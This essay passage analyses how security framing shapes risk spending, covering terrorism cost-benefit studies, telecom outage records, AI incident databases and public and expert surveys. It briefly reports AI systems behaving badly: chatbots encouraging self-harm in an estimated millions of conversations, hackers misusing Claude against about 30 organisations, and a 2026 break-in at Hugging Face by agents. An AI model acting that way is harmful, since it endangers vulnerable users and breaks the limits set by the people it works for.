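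For *R*, Stewart and Mueller assume that intelligence work, passenger checks, airport screening and other measures on the ground remove half of the risk. They assume that passengers and crew who fight back, the locked cockpit door, and air marshals remove the other half in equal shares of 16.67% each.

The doors cost about $40 million a year and prevent 16.67% of 300 deaths, or 50. That is about $800,000 per life saved.

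Air marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the seats that airlines give up. They can only help on flights they are on. Stewart and Mueller assume this is 10% of flights, about double the usual estimate, to allow for the possibility that the service picks riskier ones. That reduces *R* to 1.67%, or five lives a year, at a cost of $180 million per life saved. American regulators usually set the limit between $1 million and $10 million per life saved, which the marshals far exceed, while the doors are well within it.

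Most of these inputs are guesses, and the equal split between doors, marshals and passengers is close to arbitrary, so the table below changes one assumption at a time. Stewart and Mueller calculated the first four rows, and the last two use the same formula with other attack rates.

| Assumption changed | Cockpit doors, cost per life saved | Air marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $180 million |
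| Measures on the ground remove 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |
| Measures on the ground remove none of the risk | $400,000 | $90 million |
| Passengers and crew do not fight back | $533,000 | $120 million |
| An attack like 2001 every year | $80,000 | $18 million |
| An attack like 2001 every century | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

The attack rate greatly changes the figures in both columns, but by the same proportion, so air marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as doors in every row. Doors are therefore the better first purchase whatever the attack rate. Marshals would come first only if they were far more effective than doors. Even if marshals stopped every hijacking on their flights and no other measure worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

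Both measures arose from fear of the same attack, and officials justified both on security grounds. Security framing can therefore lead a government to adopt cost-effective measures as well as wasteful ones.

### Attacks that never happened

Defenders of the spending reply that few people die from terrorism because the spending works. Former vice president Dick Cheney said in 2009 that the security measures adopted after the attacks had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. Comparing actual deaths from terrorism with deaths in bathtubs, as sceptics often do, does not answer this argument. The formula above addresses it better because *F* is the number of deaths that would occur without the measures, although nobody can observe that number.

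Break-even analysis gets round the difficulty by turning the calculation around. Instead of estimating how many attacks would happen, the analyst works out how many would have to happen for the measure to pay for itself:

break-even attacks per year = *C* / (*R* × *L*)

Here *L* is the loss from one successful attack, including deaths, injuries and damage. Mueller and Stewart applied this to the extra $75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new money removed another 45%. Their standard attack was the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square, New York, in 2010. The spending would break even only if, without any security measures, terrorists carried out 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day.

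That break-even rate is absurd, as Mueller and Stewart intend, but it depends on the size of the attack. Their result implies a loss of about $100 million per attack. With a loss of $25 billion, which they use elsewhere for the bombing of an airliner, the rate drops to about seven attacks a year. With a $5 trillion catastrophe, it drops to one every 30 years. Break-even analysis shows what defenders of a programme have to believe about the likelihood of an attack, but others still have to judge whether they agree.

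Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* reviews 124 plots by Islamist extremists in the United States between September 2001 and the end of 2017 to show how little the money prevented. The plotters carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten, an average of six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97. Mueller and Stewart found most of those plotters naive and disorganised, and guess that without arrests the toll might have risen to 12 or 18 a year. Officials often claim to have foiled many more plots in secret, but Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher with the necessary security clearances, said he had seen no significant ones. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that security measures deterred many people, since anyone who gives up on attacking an airport can attack a shopping centre instead.

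This is good evidence against Cheney's claim but weaker evidence against a more modest one. Court records only contain plots that somebody started, so they can't show whether border checks or spying abroad stopped a more capable group before it started one. The shopping centre argument also partly works against Mueller and Stewart. If locked doors make terrorists give up on airliners and use cars or guns instead, the doors have probably saved lives, because such attacks usually kill far fewer people than the hijackers did in 2001.

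### Rare and very large events

Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, discusses a statistical objection from the journalist Justin Fox. Household accidents are numerous, small and unrelated, so their total barely changes from year to year. Terrorism has a heavy or fat tail, meaning a few huge events account for much of the harm. Fox argues that even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict the next year. American house prices had not fallen nationally for more than 50 years before 2006, and then they did. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff told Fox that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong".

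Mueller and Stewart answer that tornado deaths also vary up to twentyfold from year to year, and nobody thinks tornadoes are beyond analysis. But terrorism deaths are much more uneven. According to their table, terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States between 1970 and 2016, and 2,982 of them (86%) died in 2001. Leaving out 2001 lowers the average from 74 deaths a year to about ten, which makes the average an unreliable basis for a budget.

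Their better reply is that the calculation for cockpit doors and air marshals already allows for this. It assumes a repeat of the 2001 attacks every decade, although no other terrorist attack has done even a tenth as much damage, and air marshals still fail the cost-benefit test.

The objection is more serious for attacks worse than any so far. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or others, at 20% a year. That implies a 91% chance of at least one explosion over the eleven years to 2018, but none occurred. Mueller and Stewart treat this as a refutation, and it nearly refutes Garwin's figure. But if the true chance were 1% a year, the probability of no explosion in eleven years would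 be 90%. If such an explosion killed 100,000 people, a 1% chance would mean an expected 1,000 deaths a year, which is far more than the historical average of 74 and would still justify a lot of spending.

A heavy tail, however, is an argument only for measures that work against the worst events. Mueller and Stewart point out that a government worried about nuclear terrorism should keep track of nuclear material and run sting operations against smugglers. Guards and barriers at public buildings would do little against an atomic bomb. Officials who rely on this argument should name the event they fear and explain how their programme would stop it.

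The same approach suits catastrophic AI risk, which has no record of deaths to average. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The programme breaks even when that chance would otherwise be 1%. People can agree on this threshold even if they disagree about the probability.

### Harm beyond deaths

A third objection is that terrorism causes harm beyond the deaths. The columnist Janan Ganesh, whom Anderson quotes, wrote that "bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without a threat to civil order", while deaths from terrorism could not. Attacks can frighten people away from travel, damage trust between neighbours and bring down governments. Fischhoff adds that people accept risks that come with a benefit, as the risks of bathing do.

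Economic damage is fairly easy to include. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) assumed that the bombing of an airliner would cause $25 billion in direct and indirect losses. They multiplied this by a 15% yearly chance of an attempt and by the 0.07% reduction in risk from air marshals, which gives a benefit of about $2.6 million. They assign $105.5 million of the marshals' budget to stopping bombs, so each dollar buys about two cents of benefit. A dollar spent on sniffer dogs returns 44 cents, and a dollar spent on checkpoint screening returns 15 cents.

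These returns are low partly because the calculation removes one measure at a time and keeps all the others. In this model, the full set of defences defeats 93% of attempts, and would still defeat 90% without any checkpoint screening. This assumes that terrorists wouldn't try more often without screening, but they surely would. The method is reasonable for air marshals, whom few attackers would expect to meet, but much less so for screening. It also can't justify scrapping all the measures that fail the test at once, because each result assumes that the others remain.

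Damage to trust and politics is harder to measure in money. Mueller and Stewart argue that much of it comes from the response instead of the attack, and that the cheapest counterterrorism measure is not to overreact. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in the 2001 attacks, but it did not respond by sending troops abroad or declaring a war on terror.

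That is sensible advice for a president but less useful to the official who runs airport security. If that official expects the next attack to start a war, preventing the attack also prevents the war, and the benefit is much larger than the deaths from the attack alone suggest. Treating terrorism as a threat to the nation's survival makes a drastic response more likely. Such a response increases the losses that follow each attack, and those losses then justify giving terrorism priority. A cost-benefit analysis that takes the reaction as given will support spending that would be unnecessary if the country reacted less drastically.

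### Misallocation and its causes

Spending more on a risk that kills fewer people can be justified if the next dollar would prevent more harm there than elsewhere. Some heart disease deaths could not be prevented by any affordable programme, while a strong door can be worth buying to guard against an attack that may never come. To show misallocation, researchers have to compare what different programmes would achieve with the same money.

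Stewart and Mueller use smoke alarms as a comparison, and say they save a life for $200,000. They appear to have misread their source, since the passage they quote gives $200,000 per *year* of life saved. If a typical victim would have lived another 40 years, a smoke alarm programme costs about $8 million per life saved. That is much more than cockpit doors cost per life saved, but less than a twentieth as much as air marshals. On this evidence, the United States could have saved more lives by moving money from air marshals to smoke alarms, and this conclusion holds despite the error and under most changes to the assumptions.

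However, this doesn't show that the security frame caused the misallocation, because ordinary regulators make equally expensive choices. According to a table in Mueller and Stewart, seat belts and air bags cost about $140,000 per life saved. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1989 ban on asbestos, which was not framed as a security measure, cost $187 million per life saved, about as much as air marshals. One likely influence on spending is dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, which surveys have measured for many risks. Dread could raise spending on terrorism directly and also make the public readier to accept a security frame. The frame and the spending would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

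The history of American spending can't separate the effect of the security frame from that of the attacks, because the attacks, the talk of war and the first emergency money all came within days of each other. Comparing countries helps a little. Britain may face a greater threat from terrorists at home than the United States does, and its government also treats terrorism as a matter of national security. Yet Mueller and Stewart report that Britain, Canada and Australia each spend much less than half as much as the United States on homeland security, in proportion to their size. Governments that adopt a security frame evidently still have a lot of freedom over how much they spend.

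The most suggestive comparison comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which deals with floods and hurricanes as well as terrorism. In 2010 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called the department's risk models for natural hazards "near state of the art". For terrorism, the committee found no methods good enough to support the department's spending decisions. This gap is consistent with the idea that a security label protects programmes from scrutiny. But floods also leave long records and, unlike terrorists, don't adapt to defences, so the department would probably have had better models for them even if nobody had called terrorism a security matter.

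## What incident records show about digital failures and AI harms

Deaths are a poor measure of many technology risks, because a phone network outage or a frozen banking app seldom kills anyone directly. Incident records cover more of the damage. They list what went wrong and often why, so they can help show whether the attackers governments warn about also cause most of the incidents.

### Why phone and internet networks fail

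Telecom companies in the European Union have to report serious outages to national regulators, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts that year's 188 incidents by cause and measures damage in user hours lost, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they went without service. A three-hour failure that cuts off 1,000 people counts as 3,000 user hours lost.

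| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost | User hours lost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 548 million (31%) | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 million (23%) | 11.5 million |
| Natural events | 25 (13%) | 605 million (35%) | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 (8%) | 184 million (11%) | 12.3 million |

Malicious actions caused about a tenth of the lost user hours, or 184 million, and hacking accounted for hardly any of these. Arson accounted for 93 million, cable cutting for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million. Faulty software updates and other changes, which ENISA counts partly as system failures and partly as human errors, led to the loss of more than 500 million hours.

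The leading accidental cause of lost hours varies from year to year. In 2023 system failures caused 88% of lost hours and natural events only 2%, but in 2024 floods and storms made natural events the largest cause. Malicious actions accounted for a small share in both years, and for 6% of all incidents between 2012 and 2024.

Incident records are strong evidence about outages but provide almost no evidence about spying, because an intelligence service that wants to listen to phone calls needs the network to keep working. Western governments that removed Chinese equipment from their networks feared spying as well as sabotage. A peacetime record also cannot show what a hostile state would do with its access during a war. A government could therefore accept every number in the table and still give foreign intelligence services a high priority, but it would have more trouble defending a telecoms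 policy that dealt only with them.

The pattern also depends on the sector. ENISA's *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (2025) covers companies that issue things like electronic signatures and website certificates. System failures caused more than half of their incidents, but malicious actions caused over 92% of the user hours lost.

ENISA's combined figures for 2025, which cover many sectors, appear to show malicious actions overtaking malfunctions, which had dominated for years. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, suspects that a new EU reporting law explains at least part of the change. In the Austrian data, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones, so a rise in voluntary reporting could look like a rise in attacks. Lendl considers the EU figures unfit for making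 decisions.

National figures for 2025 are inconclusive. Belgian organisations reported nearly 70% more incidents than the year before, which Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) attributes to stricter rules, better detection and growing pressure from attackers. In Portugal, power cuts and natural events still caused most of the 87 incidents the telecoms regulator recorded, according to Lisboeta.news' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026).

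### The CrowdStrike outage

Faulty updates can also do major damage outside telecoms. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of hackers. On July 19, 2024, it sent Windows computers around the world a small file describing a technique that hackers had recently begun to use. The file required the software to check 21 values, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory beyond the supplied values and crashed. Windows crashed too, because the software ran in the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files had never needed the 21st value.

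CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

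Concern about attackers explains much of what went wrong in the CrowdStrike outage, although no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's software ran in the core of Windows so that it could see what hackers were doing and would be hard for them to switch off. The company sent the kind of update file that caused the outage to all its customers at once so that hackers would have little time to use a new technique. Software companies often test updates on a small group of machines first, and CrowdStrike now does this for these files too. Judging whether the software did more harm than good would also require counting the break-ins it prevented, which outage records don't include.

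### The outages of November 2026

A string of failures between November 11 and 17, 2026, led many people to suspect an attack. Microsoft's email and office tools went down first. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded aircraft across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug then delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and on November 17 Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the NSA all had outages.

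In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Trump administration saw "zero" sign that the outages were linked or caused by criminals or other attackers. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents were not to blame.

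AI played an indirect part in at least one case. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the NSA's own security patching took its network offline.

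Patching more slowly is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to take security patches apart and work out which flaws they fix. Testing a patch for two weeks gives attackers two weeks to do this, though installing it the same day may break something. Goldstein (2026) argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the outages are frightening because no attacker caused them. The lack of an attacker at least suggests that money for testing updates and keeping backup systems ready would be well spent even if no attack ever came.

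News also broke the same month of a real attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system. Such a breach can happen without interrupting any service, so it may never appear in outage statistics.

### How researchers record AI harms

Nobody records AI failures as systematically as ENISA records telecom outages, so researchers rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database, which began as a spreadsheet in 2018, accepts reports from anyone, and human editors review them. It held 6,173 reports as of May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Many reports describe the same event, so the number of incidents is much smaller. Sean McGregor, whose organisation maintains the database, explains that the founders chose the word "incident" over "accident" because they also wanted to include deliberate harm.

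The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports of AI incidents and hazards, meaning potential dangers. One entry, OECD's *US Government Flags Anthropic's Mythos AI as National Security Risk* (2026), describes how the Pentagon and the White House labelled an AI model a national security risk because they worried that its powerful cyber capabilities could be misused. Government warnings can therefore end up in a database that people consult to find out what has gone wrong, so the database is not a fully independent check on those warnings.

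According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's incident tracker takes all of its cases, about 1,600, from the AI Incident Database. A language model classifies each case by type of risk, whether a person or an AI system caused it, and whether the harm was intentional. The model also scores the severity of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, and rates each incident's effect on national security. The Initiative reports that the model agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating the trends as indicative.

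### What the databases contain

Fraud and deepfakes make up much of the recent record of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, most incidents involving a malicious actor in the past three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks on people, and very few were cyberattacks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among Americans or failed to discourage it.

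| Type of case | What the records contain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 296 incidents, March 2017 to September 2025 | Abraham and colleagues |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| Image, voice and video generators, for any purpose | About half of reported incidents | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| Unsafe chatbot responses about self-harm (US) | 2 entries for 2024, 12 for 2025 | Mengesha and colleagues |
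| Self-driving cars | 75 incidents, July 2014 to February 2025 | Abraham and colleagues |
| Cyberattacks | Very few of the incidents with a malicious actor | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| High impact on national security, of any type | 10 incidents in 2023, 29 in 2024 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |

The rows overlap, since a scam that fakes a relative's voice belongs in several of them. Discrimination is harder to count. The American Civil Liberties Union knows of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which police had relied on facial recognition, but most discrimination is less visible than a wrongful arrest.

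Cases of people using AI to help make weapons are rare. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. No known attacker has used AI to build a biological or nuclear weapon.

The share of recorded AI incidents involving intentional harm grew every year from 2021 to 2025, so governments are not obviously wrong to focus on people who intend harm. But most of these people are fraudsters and makers of fake videos, and their victims are usually individuals. President Trump's order on AI security is mainly about intruders who threaten the nation's computer systems. A security frame may therefore draw attention to the wrong attackers in AI, while in telecom outages it draws attention to attackers even though accidents cause most of the damage.

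### Why the counts mislead

Incident counts based on news stories reflect what editors consider newsworthy. Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where this can be measured, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies reported at least one collision every month and as many as 22, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. This is partly because minor scrapes aren't newsworthy and wouldn't be expected in a database of notable failures. Still, the database would have been little better than chance at distinguishing months with many collisions from months with few.

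Incident databases can also influence news coverage. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story about the post under a headline that called it a study. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, cite this as a warning about how eagerly the public takes up such claims.

Harm that is spread thinly over many people mostly goes unrecorded. The database has 12 entries for self-harm in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in roughly 4 million conversations that year. They started with the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs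 of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this figure to all chatbots. They then multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI judged undesirable, which fell from about 60% to 8% as the company improved its models.

That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesirable responses in conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in easier ones. But even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, it would be 40,000, compared with 12 entries, some of which describe safety tests or general warnings.

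The same estimate shows that a rising count does not necessarily mean a more dangerous product. Harmful conversations increased by about 70% between 2024 and 2025, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations about self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The risk per conversation therefore fell by almost half. Regulators need the rate to judge whether chatbots are improving, while health ministries need the total to plan crisis services.

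Discrimination is even less visible, because the victims often don't know about it. If a bank's software turns down 2,000 applicants a year whom a fair system would have accepted, each gets an ordinary letter of refusal. Someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to notice the pattern, and usually only the bank can do that.

Some cyberattacks also go unrecorded, so the small number on record is weak evidence that they are rare. Attackers don't publicise their attacks, victims may prefer to keep quiet, and intelligence agencies may classify what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The public knows about this campaign because the company chose to publish it. A database might count the whole campaign as one incident, the same as a single fake video. Mengesha and colleagues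 found the public data on both cyberattacks and deepfake scams too poor to show whether either risk was rising or falling.

McGregor observes that companies cooperate on security flaws because this makes everyone's products more secure, whereas a record of accidents and malfunctions could help someone sue them. If so, companies have more reason to share security flaws than accidents, and their disclosures will tend to make AI look like a security problem. McGregor also argues that misuse becomes a security incident when someone gets a model to do something its owner has forbidden, so what counts as a security incident depends partly on a company's rules.

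Reporting laws could correct some of these biases, but the American ones concentrate on extreme risks. California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires the reports to be published. The EU's AI Act reaches more companies, but Mengesha and colleagues note that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that nobody is required to combine or publish the reports. American officials will therefore get their most reliable reports about the risks with the fewest cases, and will keep learning about fraud and bad advice largely from complaints, lawsuits and newspapers.

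*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an incident record built around national security. It offers a new definition of an AI incident and would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model and to report incidents to a government agency afterwards. Officials would probably learn more about attacks. But if this became the government's main record, harms such as bad advice to a suicidal teenager might not count as incidents.

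### Disasters that have not happened

Incident databases cover only past events, so, as with terrorism, the absence of a catastrophe from the record does not rule out a future one. The 296 deepfake incidents are good evidence that deepfakes deserve money and staff, but they are not evidence against devoting resources to the risk of an engineered pandemic.

Near misses could narrow the gap, because they show how a disaster might begin without anyone suffering one. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents would rank well below many ordinary frauds for harm done, but high among events that worry engineers. Even compulsory reporting systems record few near misses, though. ENISA's figures for 2024 include only one among 188 telecom incidents.

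## Surveys of the public, security officials and AI experts

Nobody can count the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened, so governments rely partly on people's judgement of what is dangerous. Surveys measure this threat perception and help test the common explanation that voters demand security spending because they greatly overestimate how many people terrorists and other enemies kill.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

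In *Rating the risks* (1979), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community club and a group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the club members ranked it eighth. Compared with the other three groups, the experts rated nuclear power as much less risky, and surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

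Slovic and colleagues found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' risk scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with deaths per year. The public's scores followed them only moderately well.

Part of the gap came from what people imagined as the worst case. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the chance of such an accident in any year at about one in two million.

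Each group also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to face the risk, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) had introduced this "psychometric" approach the year before. Many of the ratings were correlated, since people usually saw the risks they chose as familiar and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores.

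Two scores were enough to summarise the nine characteristics. One mostly captured how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed, and the other how much people dreaded it and how likely it was to kill. Psychologists later named them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine characteristics, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did far better. In *Rating the Risks*, dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly, but none of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' ratings.

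*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occurred. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare ones and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of deaths reported in newspapers, although newspapers may also write about what already interests their readers.

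Slovic and colleagues refused to call the public's fear of nuclear power irrational, because experts had been wrong before, for example when they let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range, and could be badly overconfident. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the right answer, but none of the seven ranges included it. So when the public disagrees with experts, that does not by itself show that the public is wrong, especially about accidents too rare to have a record.

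### Which victims deserve protection

People can fear a hazard without wanting the government to spend more on it. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Friedman criticises surveys that, as often happens, ask what worries people and treat the answers as measures of both perceived danger and spending preferences. His own survey measured the two separately for 100 risks, including all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, as well as possible catastrophes such as nuclear war.

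About 3,000 Americans compared random pairs of risks. They answered questions such as which risk killed more Americans in the previous year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, which the federal government had more responsibility for reducing, and which it should spend more money on. Each person made 60 choices, and a risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. Choosing between two risks forced people to make trade-offs, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything a top priority.

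Respondents were fairly well informed. The correlation between their ranking of deaths and the actual numbers was 0.82, and they picked the deadlier risk 72% of the time. But their spending priorities often had little to do with the number of deaths, as some of the rankings from Friedman's appendix show:

| Risk (rank out of 100) | Priority for spending | Perceived deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
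|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 17 | 90 | 34 | 4 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 11 | 1 |
| Smoking | 45 | 1 | 72 | 35 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 |

Friedman estimated how each perception related to priority when the others stayed the same. A risk that won ten more comparisons in every hundred on unfairness won about four more on priority. The figure was about three for government responsibility and about one for harm, which was not statistically significant. Perceived harm alone explained 33% of the variation in priorities. Adding fairness and responsibility raised this to 83%. The pattern was similar for Republicans and Democrats and for people with and without degrees.

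This is strong evidence against the simplest claim about ignorance, that people prioritise terrorism because they don't know how many people it kills compared with other risks. Most people who want more money for counterterrorism than for road safety already know that cars kill more Americans, so telling them so would probably change few minds. To persuade them, a critic would have to argue about values, for instance by saying that a child killed by a careless driver is as much a victim of injustice as a child killed by a bomb.

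Respondents were still wrong about some risks, though. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, but it killed far fewer than 1,000 Americans in 2015, so it belonged no higher than 70th. They also thought homicide killed more people than strokes or diabetes, much as people had in the 1970s. And a ranking can't show how large people think the differences in deaths are. Someone may know that cars kill more people than terrorists but think the ratio is five to one, when it is in the hundreds or more. Friedman replies that even if voters believed terrorists killed 10,000 Americans a year, that would still be a small fraction of the deaths from diabetes or air pollution.

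A more serious problem is that the survey shows only correlations. Friedman accepts that people who already want to fight terrorism may call it unfair to justify themselves. Fairness also overlaps with dread. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents tended to call a risk unfair when victims couldn't control their exposure, when someone had inflicted the harm on purpose, or when it caused extreme suffering. Lack of control also helped make nuclear power frightening in the 1970s. But self-reported worry, Friedman's closest measure of dread, added little to his predictions once he had included his other measures.

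People's references to deliberate harm are relevant to the security frame because they suggest a moral reason for putting adversarial risks first. The frame could also raise a risk's priority without making anyone think it more dangerous, by convincing people that the government is responsible for addressing it. Friedman leaves open how easily a change of wording could shift such judgements, and finding out requires an experiment.

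Voters' wishes do not fully explain security budgets. Respondents to Friedman's survey ranked warfare 24th for spending, behind diabetes and prescription drug abuse, yet the United States spends enormous sums on defence. AI also ranked low, but that result is out of date because the survey took place several years before ChatGPT was released.

### What Americans think about the AI race

More recent polls have asked Americans about competition with China over AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely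 to do so than those under 30 (56% against 26%).

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) has a more emphatic title but reports results similar to Pew's. In a survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. "Crucial" is a strong word for this group, since a 6 is only just above the midpoint. 37% gave it a 10, close to Pew's 43%.

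RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. But respondents rated leadership without having to give anything up for it, and nearly everyone would like their country to be ahead in something useful. Under Friedman's method, they would have chosen between spending money on staying ahead of China and spending it on stopping AI fraud, and their answers might have been quite different.

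RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It infers that they support leadership more because of the technology's promise than because they fear China. If so, public support for American leadership is weak evidence that the public sees AI as a security threat. Pew found that many people also worry about economic effects: 51% expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7% expect AI to narrow it.

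### What security practitioners worry about

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Nearly half had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. When respondents ranked AI's threats to American national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, more than any other threat. Automated disinformation came second. Seventy percent thought AI already made the development of biological weapons meaningfully more likely or would do so within three years.

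Respondents with a security background also worried about accidents, at least in systems they know well. On the use of AI in nuclear command, 62% named mistaken or ambiguous warnings as a top risk, and the same share named officers trusting a machine too much under time pressure. In their written answers, most feared nuclear use caused by error more than a deliberate attack. A security background therefore does not prevent people from recognising non-adversarial risks, although the accidents here are military ones.

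Respondents gave much less weight to privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The institute suggests that the security community may lack technical expertise. A simpler explanation is that the survey asked about threats to the nation, and intelligence agencies find the same ability useful. The institute lists making sense of scattered public data as AI's top value for intelligence work. If an AI system can guess a person's illness from shopping records, that person loses privacy whether the government using it is foreign or their own.

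AI companies have used national security to argue against regulation, but these practitioners mostly want more of it. On cybersecurity, 93% favoured some regulatory standard, though they disagreed about what kind. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they also feared the government's dependence on the AI industry's expertise would let companies shape the rules in their own interest.

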